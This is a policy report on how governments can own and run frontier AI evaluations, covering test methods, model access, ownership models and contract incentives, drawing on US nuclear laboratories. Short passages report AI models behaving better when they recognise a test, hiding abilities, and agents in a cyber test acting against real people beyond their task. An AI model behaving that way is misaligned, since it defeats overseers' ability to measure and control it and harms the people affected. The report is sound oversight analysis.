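# Institutional models for giving governments hands-on capacity to evaluate frontier AI

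## What hands-on testing requires and who can own and run it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Since 2023, several governments have founded bodies to run such tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three as technical government institutions that have a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers.

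The best AI models keep improving, so any definition of frontier AI needs a cut-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The companies that train these models, known as developers, own them. Private companies also hold most of the computing power and employ most of the experts.

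Hands-on capacity is a state's ability to run, interpret and repeat evaluations itself, without relying on the developer's account. Brundage and colleagues think that reading what developers publish is not enough, because many of the details that matter are confidential and take expertise to interpret, and because developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use those details.

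### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISSI (then called CAISI), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, whose *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow.

The center didn't need permission to obtain the model because DeepSeek had released its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Most leading American models are closed, so evaluators need an agreement with the developer. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before release.

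The center then chose nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, across cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Most were public. A public benchmark's questions may have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score shows little. The center therefore included two benchmarks that it considered uncontaminated. One was its own PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. The center committed to the suite in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks based on their results.

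The center ran the model on cloud-based H200 and B200 chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to rule out a faulty set-up as a cause of low results. For tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, the center set a fixed budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

Judging the result took some statistics. The center borrowed a method from school testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

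p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. Fitting this relationship to all the scores at once gives each model a capability rating, and every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 was rated 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was rated 1260. With that 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about twelve times DeepSeek V4's.

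The center published its findings on 1 May. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was level with American models about two months old, but the center found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. V4 scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on a public set of hard science questions, but 44% against 78% on PortBench. The center's results also depend on how it runs the tests. It notes that its scores on one popular software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token budgets. A government that cannot build or check evaluations itself has to trust someone else's results.

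### What the test is of, and how much access it needs

The DeepSeek test measured capability. A second kind of test checks whether safeguards (a model's trained refusals and the filters around it) stop a user who wants help with a cyberattack. A third examines the model's own conduct, for example whether it deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions.

Capability and safeguards need separate tests, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to overrun, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes tested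 the closed American models with their system-level safeguards off so that refusals would not lower the scores. They reported separately that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the step count is better evidence of how the models rank than of the danger to a well-guarded firm.

Conduct is harder to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Bad conduct can also appear during tests of something else. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents (AI models that act through software tools) with internet access for a cyber capability test used it to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task.

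How much an evaluator can learn depends on the access the developer provides. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort this access by depth. At the shallowest level, the evaluator uses the public interface like any customer, with filters on and limits on the number of queries. If the model scores low, the evaluator often cannot tell whether it is unable to do the task or something stopped it. Testing a version with safeguards reduced or removed settles much of that doubt. So does seeing the model's raw reasoning, the working text it produces on the way to an answer, which can reveal a refusal or a suspiciously weak effort. Charnock and colleagues still class all this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only the text going in and coming out.

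Grey-box access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, lets an evaluator see the probabilities the model assigns to each next word and some of its internal activity, and train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access opens the rest of the model's interior, and they cite experiments in which white-box methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning alone had missed. It also carries the greatest risk of theft, since someone with that much access may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators can do some of this work without holding the weights, by visiting the developer's site or working through an interface to its servers.

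Definitions of these access terms vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs and system prompts but not to the model's internals. Its typical black-box investigator is an external regulator, who can get more access only if the model's holder cooperates.

The length of access limits an evaluation as much as its depth does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

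### Seven inputs

Hands-on capacity depends on expert staff, access to the model, computing power, a secure site, knowledge of threats, independence, and a process for using findings in decisions.

Hands-on testing first requires staff who can write the tests and notice when a bad score comes from a bad setting. Developers want the same people and pay them more. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with drawing top technical talent into government anyway. CAISI is in a weaker position. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November 2026, describes it as tiny and without a permanent leader.

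Even an institute with good staff needs access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share anything and relies on developers' goodwill. Access can also depend on the developer's home government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models before the British institute tested them. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported that the White House backed down within about three weeks.

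Computing power is partly a matter of money, since a state can rent it, as CAISSI did for DeepSeek V4. Larger tasks cost more to run, and each attempt on the simulated company network could use up to 100 million tokens. Testing also depends on where the model runs. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the two institutes to a selection of their cyber tests, so its overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

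A secure site has to protect the model from theft and stop it from acting outside the test environment. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its AI agents acted against real people. It also tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and rethought how it designs tests. It resumed most evaluation work around the end of September 2026, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence authority.

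Evaluators need to understand threats to know what to test. A chemistry test is of little use unless its author knows which steps impede someone trying to make a weapon, and some of that knowledge is classified. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations, but its May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government can take part. Private firms also contribute tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that the data company Scale AI published to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

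Independence means, first of all, independence from developers. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors, though "entirely" is too strong because CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. A testing body can also lean towards its own government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the Associated Press report, says that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that the center's remit includes both testing American and foreign systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

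The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 could still be right, and others can check much of the reasoning because the method is published. A second measurement from an institution that answers to a different government is more helpful. UK AISI found V4 and another recent open model four to seven months behind closed frontier models on cyber tasks. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different subjects, but a reader who saw only the American figure would have had a somewhat more favorable view of the American lead.

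Finally, testing needs a route from finding to decision. In the spring of 2026 UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially more capable in cyber offence than any model it had tested before. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports this finding and the letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that two ministers sent to British businesses on 15 April. The route was short but led only to a mild decision, since the letter warned firms about their defences and imposed no requirements on developers. UK AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements. It also says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, which means that a test shortly before release may come too late for some of them.

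### Who owns and who operates

Institutions that do technical work for a state differ in who owns the facility and who runs it from day to day.

| | Public employees run it | An outside organisation runs it |
|---|---|---|
| **The state owns it** | GOGO (government-owned, government-operated): NIST's laboratories in Boulder, Colorado | GOCO (government-owned, contractor-operated): Los Alamos National Laboratory |
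| **A private body owns it** | Rare, with no standard example | COCO (contractor-owned, contractor-operated): the Aerospace Corporation |

UK AISI is a directorate of a government department, so it belongs with the Boulder laboratories. Los Alamos dates from the wartime atomic bomb project, when the federal government owned the site, buildings and equipment and the University of California supplied the employees and managers. Of the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, 16 are now government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL). *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*, by its director, Anderson, argues that public operation makes it an "honest broker" and keeps in-house the expertise that procurement decisions need. Anderson was promoting his own laboratory, but his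 point about procurement is a serious one, because a buyer who understands the work is harder to fool.

American procurement law does not limit government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratories to physics. These laboratories usually run under management and operating contracts, which, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.601 Definition*, can cover a government-owned or government-controlled "testing establishment" devoted to an agency's major programs. An AI testing site could fit that description.

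Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which universities, non-profits or companies run for a sponsoring agency, can be government-owned (GOCO) or contractor-owned (COCO). The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* calls them a special type of GOCO. But an older table on the website of the Japanese research institute AIST lists the Aerospace Corporation's center, which does space research for the US Air Force, as COCO. The FFRDC label describes a center's relationship with its sponsor, not who owns the building. One agency can also use several forms at once. In the National Academies' *List of Federal Laboratories*, NIST's Boulder laboratories appear as GOGO and its cybersecurity center as a GOCO laboratory and FFRDC.

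Stationed inspectors fit the grid badly because they are public employees working in a COCO facility. The Pentagon places staff of its Defense Contract Management Agency inside contractors' plants to oversee work as it happens, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar for AI developers. Inspectors at a developer have its models and computers close at hand but depend on the developer for both. Hired auditors are plainly COCO, but the grid doesn't show whether the state or the developer pays them, which matters most.

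Owning a testing body is also separate from owning the models it tests. Even if CAISSI owned every chip it uses, a closed model would still belong to its developer. The developer would therefore hold what economists call residual control, the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. For example, if an agreement provides access before public release but doesn't cover models used only internally, the developer decides whether anyone else tests those internal models, unless a law requires otherwise.

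This sort of residual control can lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery. An institute that needs a developer's goodwill to see the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, and its staff may expect to work for that developer later. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that critics thought the first institutes' productive closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. Pressure from a White House office is a different problem, since the White House is not being tested, and a design that protects against one may not protect against the other.

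Comparing these arrangements therefore means asking which of the seven inputs each split of ownership and operation supplies, and how much it compromises the others. Access to closed models is difficult because every arrangement in the grid needs a law or an agreement to obtain it.

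## How ownership and operation shape incentives

A government that hires a laboratory to test AI models can specify in the contract how many tests to run and when to deliver the results. But it can't easily specify how hard the laboratory should try to draw out a dangerous ability, or how suspicious the laboratory should be of an oddly low score. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete.

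The choice between hiring a firm and using the state's own staff matters mainly because contracts can't cover everything. If they could, the state could demand the same work from either. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models the difference as one of residual control. A private owner can change how a facility works without asking anyone, as long as the contract doesn't forbid the change, while a public manager needs the state's approval.

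### The model

A government pays a manager a fixed price to provide a basic service. The manager can put effort into two kinds of change that the contract neither requires nor forbids. Effort *e* cuts costs by c(e) but also lowers quality by b(e). Effort *i* improves quality by β(i), net of any extra running costs. In a testing laboratory, the manager might put *e* into finding ways to reuse old tests or replace experienced evaluators with cheaper ones, and *i* into developing a new method for catching models that hide their abilities.

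Both sides can see these changes, but neither can prove them to a court, so the original contract cannot reward or punish them. The two sides can still bargain afterwards, and the model assumes that they split the gains equally. Counting everything in money, including the manager's effort, the total surplus over the basic service is

S = c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

At the social optimum, one more unit of either effort brings in exactly the one unit it costs. Writing c′ for the extra saving from a little more effort, and likewise for the others, the conditions are

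c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

A private owner instead chooses

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

The owner is paid a fixed price, so it keeps all the savings from cutting costs, while the public bears any loss of quality. The owner therefore ignores that loss and cuts costs too much. It gains from improving quality only if the government, its only customer, agrees to pay more. Bargaining gives the owner only half the value of an improvement, so it makes too few of them.

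A public manager chooses

(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1.

Under public ownership, b′ is again part of the manager's incentive, because the state must approve each change and takes the lost quality into account. But the state can also have someone else carry out the manager's idea. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that depends on this particular manager. The state and the manager bargain over only that share, and the manager gets half of it. Public managers therefore do too little of both kinds of work.

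### A worked example

Suppose a testing laboratory has c = 4√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5, and that cutting costs does heavy damage to quality, with b = 3√e. Every saving then reduces the value of quality by three quarters of the amount saved.

Under private operation, c′(e) = 2/√e = 1 gives e = 4, which saves 8 but reduces quality by 6. The second condition, ½ × 2/√i = 1, gives i = 1 and an improvement worth 4. Subtracting e and i leaves a surplus of 8 − 6 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 1.

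The public manager weights every gain by λ/2 = ¼. The net saving is 4√e − 3√e = √e, so the manager chooses e so that ¼ × 1/(2√e) = 1, which makes e only 1/64. For quality, ¼ × 2/√i = 1 gives i = ¼ and an improvement worth 2. The surplus is 1/8 + 2 − 1/64 − 1/4, or about 1.86.

Now suppose the damage is light, with b = √e. The private owner behaves as before, because b doesn't affect its decision, but its cuts now do only 2 in damage and the surplus rises to 5. The public manager's net saving becomes 3√e, which gives e = 9/64 and a surplus of about 2.73.

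| | Private, heavy damage | Public, heavy damage | Private, light damage | Public, light damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain from cutting costs (c − b − e) | −2.00 | 0.11 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Net gain from improving quality (β − i) | 3.00 | 1.75 | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| Total surplus | 1.00 | 1.86 | 5.00 | 2.73 |

In both cases, the private laboratory's test improvements are worth 1.25 more. The ranking reverses because its heavy cost-cutting produces a loss of 2 when damage is heavy and a gain of 2 when damage is light. With these functions, the two arrangements tie at roughly b = 2.5√e, when each pound saved destroys about 63 pence worth of quality. Neither reaches the social optimum of 4.25 with heavy damage or 6.25 with light damage.

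The example departs from Hart and colleagues' model, which assumes that damage grows at a steady or rising rate as cuts deepen. Here, the growth slows. The solutions still hold because the net saving, c − b, has diminishing returns.

In this model, private operation is always cheaper than public operation, but its quality can be higher or lower. In the example, private quality falls by 2 when damage is heavy and rises by 2 when it is light, while public quality rises by about 1.6 in both cases.

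### Which case AI testing resembles

Hart and colleagues favour private firms for making weapons, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and because invention matters so much. They favour public employees for foreign policy, because nobody can list in advance what a diplomat will need to do, and a contractor could charge for every change of plan. AI testing also needs invention, but it is more like diplomacy in how quickly the task changes. A contract signed before a model exists can't specify in much detail which of the model's abilities will need closer testing.

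The damage from cutting corners could also be greater than in either of the worked cases. The model assumes that the harm from a cut never exceeds the savings. That assumption may fail if a laboratory skips a week of testing and misses a dangerous ability, which would strengthen the argument for public operation.

The best evidence for the model's central prediction comes from a study of ambulances in Stockholm County, *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022). Patients there were as good as randomly assigned to public or private ambulances. The private ambulances cost less and did better on contracted measures such as response time, but their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years, an outcome the contracts did not cover. Knutsson and Tyrefors found signs that the private firms had saved money on staff quality.

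By contrast, Bergman, Johansson and colleagues (2016) found in *Privatization and quality*, using data from 1990 to 2009, that privatising Swedish elderly care, along with the competition this brought, reduced mortality. This is compatible with the model, as Hart and colleagues expect private provision to do better when users can judge quality and switch providers. A government that buys classified tests from one or two laboratories would have little competition to rely on.

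### Where a contractor-run government laboratory fits

The model has no separate category for a GOCO laboratory, which the state owns and a contractor operates. Hart and colleagues say in a footnote that a company with the right to run a state-owned prison for a fixed period has residual control during that period. A GOCO laboratory on a fixed-price contract would therefore count as private.

At American GOCO laboratories, by contrast, the state usually reimburses the contractor's costs and keeps residual control of the assets. Reimbursement removes most of the gain from cutting corners, and residual control lets the state refuse changes to how the contractor uses the assets. Hart and colleagues rule out cost-sharing by assuming that nobody can verify costs, so what follows extends their model and is not one of their results.

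Suppose the contractor keeps a share *s* of any savings, so that it chooses *e* to satisfy s × c′(e) = 1. Under full reimbursement, s = 0 and the contractor does not cut costs. If it still earns half the value of better tests, the surplus in the worked example is 3.0 whether the potential damage is heavy or light. That is more than public employment yields in either case, but more than private operation yields only when damage is heavy. If the state can instead hand the contractor's ideas to a successor, as it can with a public manager's, the contractor's share of an improvement falls to a quarter and the surplus falls to 1.75. This is less than under public employment, by about 0.1 when damage is heavy and about 1 when it is light. A GOCO laboratory therefore removes one bad incentive, but it does well only if the state finds a way to reward good testing.

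Sharing a little of the savings would work even better. The ideal *s* in the example is ¼ when damage is heavy and ¾ when it is light, matching the fraction of each saving that is a real gain to society. But to set *s* correctly, the state would have to know how much quality each cut destroys, which is what it couldn't write into the contract in the first place. Reimbursement also weakens the incentive to control spending. Hart and colleagues note that paying American hospitals their costs plus a margin proved extremely expensive.

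Control over the assets helps only if someone uses it. *Private operation with public supervision* (Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, 2010) studied Brazilian prisons that private companies ran under a state-appointed supervisor with control rights. These prisons cost less than public ones and did as well or better on a range of quality indicators. They are probably the closest tested parallel to a GOCO laboratory, although a prison supervisor can recognize overcrowding or violence more easily than an official can recognize a weak AI test.

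Research contracts are a closer match on that point. *Public Contracting for Private Innovation* (Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2018) examined more than 4,000 contracts between American federal agencies and private firms. Some were grants, which gave officials no say once work had begun, and others were cooperative agreements, which let officials make decisions during the project. Agencies used cooperative agreements more often when they had staff with the relevant expertise near the firm's site, and those projects produced more patents. The grant projects would not have done as well even if agencies had switched them to cooperative agreements. Bruce and colleagues argue that a supervisor of specialised work must be both willing and able to judge it.

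### Counting tests or testing deeply

A state could try to improve a laboratory's incentives by paying for performance. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how this can backfire when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Its opening example is a teacher who earns a bonus for pupils' test scores and neglects their curiosity and creative thinking.

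For an AI laboratory, let task 1 be completing more tests, which the state can count, and task 2 be testing each model in depth, which it can't measure. In their model, the best bonus for completing tests is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of slightly more effort on the number of tests, and B₂ is the value of slightly more effort on depth. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is how much effort on depth the worker drops for each extra unit of effort on the number of tests. If finishing more tests displaces a lot of valuable investigation, the best bonus is small or even negative.

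Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a flat salary is best, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, when the unmeasured part of the work is essential and effort can move freely between tasks. If tests without any depth are worthless, a bonus for the number of tests would draw all the effort away from depth. Their argument assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems plausible for researchers who chose public service at lower pay.

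Besides setting pay, employers can shape incentives by dividing up tasks and limiting outside work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers do better to give measurable tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A laboratory could pay one team bonuses for running standard tests and pay a second team a fixed salary to investigate strange results. In the model, employers also do better to limit outside work more tightly when the main job is hard to measure, because well-paid outside projects compete for the worker's attention. This is one economic reason for the limits on outside work at federally funded research and development centers.

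The same problem applies to a contractor's award fee, the part of its payment that depends on the government's rating. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) reports that typically 10% or less of the performance fee at the American nuclear weapons laboratories depended on the quality of science and engineering. However, the study committee found no evidence that pursuing the fee had biased how the laboratories managed their science.

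### Loyalty and probity

In *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999), the economist Oliver Williamson gave another reason for keeping some work inside government. His main example was also foreign affairs, but he was less concerned with the price of changing a contract than with probity, the loyalty and integrity with which people carry out a task. A government must trust its diplomats to follow its policy and report honestly what they learn. Williamson argued that weak financial incentives, secure jobs and detailed procedures can support this trust. He knew they also make public agencies slow and costly, and he recommended public agencies only where every other arrangement would do worse.

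A more flexible contract may solve the problem with a private testing laboratory if the problem is mainly the cost of renegotiating, but it won't help much if the problem is probity. An evaluator may learn how a model could help someone build a weapon, or may have to tell a minister that a popular product is dangerous. Someone with a salary and a secure job has less to gain from softening that warning than a firm that hopes to win the next contract.

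*Private or Public?* (King and Pitchford 2008) uses similar reasoning in a model of managers who divert resources to perks or pet projects. The flat incentives of public managers can benefit society when commercially productive activity does great social harm, but tighter public control brings more bureaucracy.

Williamson's argument is weaker for oversight work. Loyalty to the government helps protect secrets, but an evaluator who is too loyal may report what the government wants to hear. *Governance as integrity* (2019) criticises his framework through a case study of internal oversight at the United Nations, and examines independence alongside probity. A public testing institute needs both, and secure jobs support independence only if ministers can't easily remove the people in them.

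### What the models leave out

Hart and colleagues assume that the official in charge can see quality even though a court can't. A ministry with no AI experts may be unable to tell a thorough test from a shallow one. It could then approve cost cuts by its own staff that harm quality, and public operation would lose its main advantage in their model.

The models also do not account for secrecy. Classified work limits which firms can compete and who can repeat a test, so bad work may go unnoticed for longer under any arrangement.

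Hart and colleagues consider only some kinds of political pressure. One is corruption, which leads politicians to privatise too much because a private owner can pay a larger bribe than a manager whom the state can replace. Another is patronage, which leads politicians to keep too many jobs in-house. They don't consider a government that wants a test to produce a particular result and could use its control over a public or GOCO laboratory to get it.

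The effect of scarce talent is less clear. A rare expert has a high λ because the state needs the expert to carry out their ideas. If λ rises from 0.5 to 1 in the worked example, the surplus from public operation rises from 1.86 to 3.19 with heavy damage and from 2.73 to 4.69 with light damage. But this assumes that the expert can bargain for half the value of a good idea, which fixed civil service pay may prevent. The model also has no rival employer offering more, whereas in reality the expert can leave for an AI company.

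The economic models also omit the developer's role as owner of the AI model under test. Hart and colleagues describe a buyer who wants quality and a provider who may skimp on it. In AI testing, a developer may prefer a shallow test and can help bring one about by limiting access, or by choosing and paying the evaluator itself.

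## How a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory works

Contractors have run government laboratories for the US Department of Energy and its predecessors for about eighty years, so their record shows how the gaps in contracts that worry economists are handled in practice. The department sets the goals and pays nearly all the costs, while the contractor employs the staff and manages the work for a fee that is small compared with the budget.

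### Wartime origin

The arrangement began with the atomic bomb project. The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) explains that the federal government employed neither the scientists who could design a bomb nor the engineers who could manufacture one. The Army's Corps of Engineers, which managed the project, therefore hired universities for the science and companies for the engineering. The University of California began operating Los Alamos in 1943.

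Congress kept the model after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the new Atomic Energy Commission, which later became part of the Department of Energy, hire contractors to operate government plants. In a 1951 report, the commission compared the relationship to that between an industrial company and its branch offices. The commission would set objectives and control security, safety and spending, while the contractor would use its own "initiative and ingenuity" to carry out the work.

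The modern version is the management and operating (M&O) contract. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 22 of these contracts in *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016). They cost almost $19 billion in fiscal year 2015. The Department of Energy employs about 14,000 people, and its M&O contractors employ about 100,000.

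Only the Department of Energy uses management and operating (M&O) contracts. Federal rules allow an agency to use one only if it has legal authority to do so and its head approves the arrangement in writing. The Commerce Department would need both before it could set up an AI testing laboratory this way.

### Choosing an operator

The current contract for Los Alamos shows how the process works. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, asked for bids in October 2017. In June 2018, NNSA (2018) announced that it had chosen Triad National Security. Triad's members are the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a non-profit that helps run several other national laboratories. Triad prepared for four months, at a fixed price of $12.4 million, and took over on 1 November.

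The department generally requires a winning bidder to set up a separate company for the site. This helps to protect sensitive information and keep the laboratory's interests apart from those of its parent organisations. The parents still bear some of the risk, because Triad's three members are jointly liable for its performance under the contract NNSA has published. If Triad moves a key manager to another job within three years without approval, it forfeits three years of that manager's reimbursable pay. This discourages bidders from naming well-known managers to win the contract and then moving them elsewhere.

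### Goals, costs and fees

Each year, NNSA and Triad try to agree on a plan that sets out what NNSA expects and how it will judge the results. If they can't agree, NNSA decides. It can also change the plan during the year, but not in the last 60 days.

The government reimburses the operator's allowable costs. Triad pays its bills from a special bank account, and the Treasury covers them overnight, so Triad doesn't have to advance its own money. The operator must pay some costs itself, such as its legal fees after it loses certain whistleblower cases. The department's inspector general and the operator's own auditors both audit the spending.

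On top of its costs, Triad earns a fixed fee of 1% of the estimated budget and an award fee that depends on its rating. These are the figures in NNSA's published contract for the first four years, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Estimated cost | Fixed fee | Award fee available | Award fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,796 | 18.0 | 22.9 | 15.2 (66%) |
| 2 | 2,002 | 20.0 | 25.5 | 22.4 (88%) |
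| 3 | 2,046 | 20.5 | 26.1 | 22.8 (87%) |
| 4 | 2,091 | 20.9 | 26.7 | 23.2 (87%) |

A single NNSA official decides the award and must explain it in a letter. Triad can't later earn any money it misses, but little money is at stake. If Triad had earned 66% in year 4, as it did in year 1, it would have lost about $5.5 million, or roughly 0.25% of the laboratory's budget. This weak incentive fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice for work that is hard to measure.

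The department's general guidance fits that advice less well. It calls for objective measures of performance wherever feasible, because such measures tie the reward more clearly to the result. At an AI testing laboratory, that could easily mean paying the contractor for the number of tests instead of their depth.

### Accidents and supervision

A fee of about $44 million would cover little of the cost of a nuclear accident. In 1957, Congress created a system that indemnifies the government's nuclear contractors, so that a university or company can run a dangerous site without risking its survival. Triad's contract includes this nuclear indemnity and another for unusually hazardous risks. The operator of an AI testing laboratory might need a similar indemnity for the theft of a developer's model, because the losses could far exceed what the operator would earn.

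Indemnity weakens the operator's incentive to prevent accidents, so the government keeps its own people nearby. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has a field office at Los Alamos, whose manager is the main contact for Triad, the laboratory's operator. NNSA staff are entitled to full access to facilities, information and Triad's personnel. Any federal or Triad employee can stop work that puts people in imminent danger, and the government's contracting officer can halt any or all of the work for 90 days. Only that officer can accept substandard work or change the contract.

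These powers come close to the residual control in Hart and colleagues' model. NNSA can even take a task away from Triad and give it to another contractor or to government employees. Triad must then let them onto the site and cooperate with them.

### Keeping or losing the contract

Since the 1990s, the department's policy has been to award M&O contracts through competition as the norm. A contract won in open competition can run for up to ten years, and officials must review it at least every five. Two years before it expires, they prepare options for the secretary of energy, who decides whether to extend the contract or seek new bids. An extension without competition can last up to five years.

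The rules give the existing operator some protection. Officials should usually replace it only if they expect a meaningful improvement in performance or cost, and they have to consider the disruption of a change. For example, UChicago Argonne, which already ran Argonne National Laboratory, received a new five-year contract starting in October 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*).

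The department can also reward good performance with a longer contract. Under one of its sample clauses, an operator that earns the top rating, "Outstanding", two years in a row gains two more years, and each further "Outstanding" year adds another. A rating of "Excellent" leaves the contract's length unchanged, and a rating of "Good" shortens it by a year. The contract can grow to 20 years, but the department expects to pay a somewhat smaller fee in exchange.

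At Los Alamos, NNSA could instead extend Triad's five-year contract by one year at a time, up to five times. It had used all five extensions by the time the first five years ended in 2023, so Triad has the contract until 2028 unless NNSA terminates it early. The prospect of another extension therefore no longer gives Triad a reason to perform well each year.

### Buildings, data, inventions and staff

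The government owns the buildings and equipment. It also owns the data that a management and operating (M&O) contractor produces under the contract, with some exceptions for the contractor's internal records. The contractor must leave behind the technical data and software it used to run the site, so that a successor can continue running it.

Universities, other non-profits and small businesses can choose to own what they invent under a federal contract, but Congress let the department keep inventions from its nuclear weapons and naval propulsion programs. An M&O contractor generally has to spend the income from patents it owns on research, education or technology transfer at the laboratory, and the government can require it to hand those patents to the next operator.

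Similar terms for an AI testing laboratory would give the state the laboratory's test questions, software and records of past results. A government that buys finished reports from a private evaluator may have none of these when it changes supplier, so it may be unable to repeat an old test on a new model.

Most staff stay when the operator changes. They get a new employer, but the department oversees their pensions and working conditions throughout. Triad also took over its predecessor's subcontracts, permits, research agreements and lawsuits. The department can therefore dismiss an operator without losing the people who know how to do the work, but the new operator also inherits any bad habits among the staff.

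### Los Alamos under three operators

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for more than sixty years, and by the end it earned less than $10 million a year for doing so. In 2006, a for-profit consortium called Los Alamos National Security took over, with the university remaining as a partner alongside the construction company Bechtel and other firms. The government hoped industrial managers would run the site better and offered them much higher fees.

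ExchangeMonitor's *LANS Earns 90% of FY16 Fee for Lab Cleanup Contract* (2017) reported that the consortium earned $9.1 million for cleaning up old waste at Los Alamos in fiscal 2016, on top of a separate $58.9 million fee. The larger fee alone is at least six times what the university had earned.

There were other new costs besides the fee. The National Academies examined the change at Los Alamos and a similar one at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. The university, as a public body, had been exempt from New Mexico's gross receipts tax, but the consortium had to pay it. The government also had to contribute $30 million to the employee pension fund at each laboratory. Together with other expenses, the changes affected the laboratories' budgets by about $100 million a year, although the National Academies warned that costs before and after were hard to compare.

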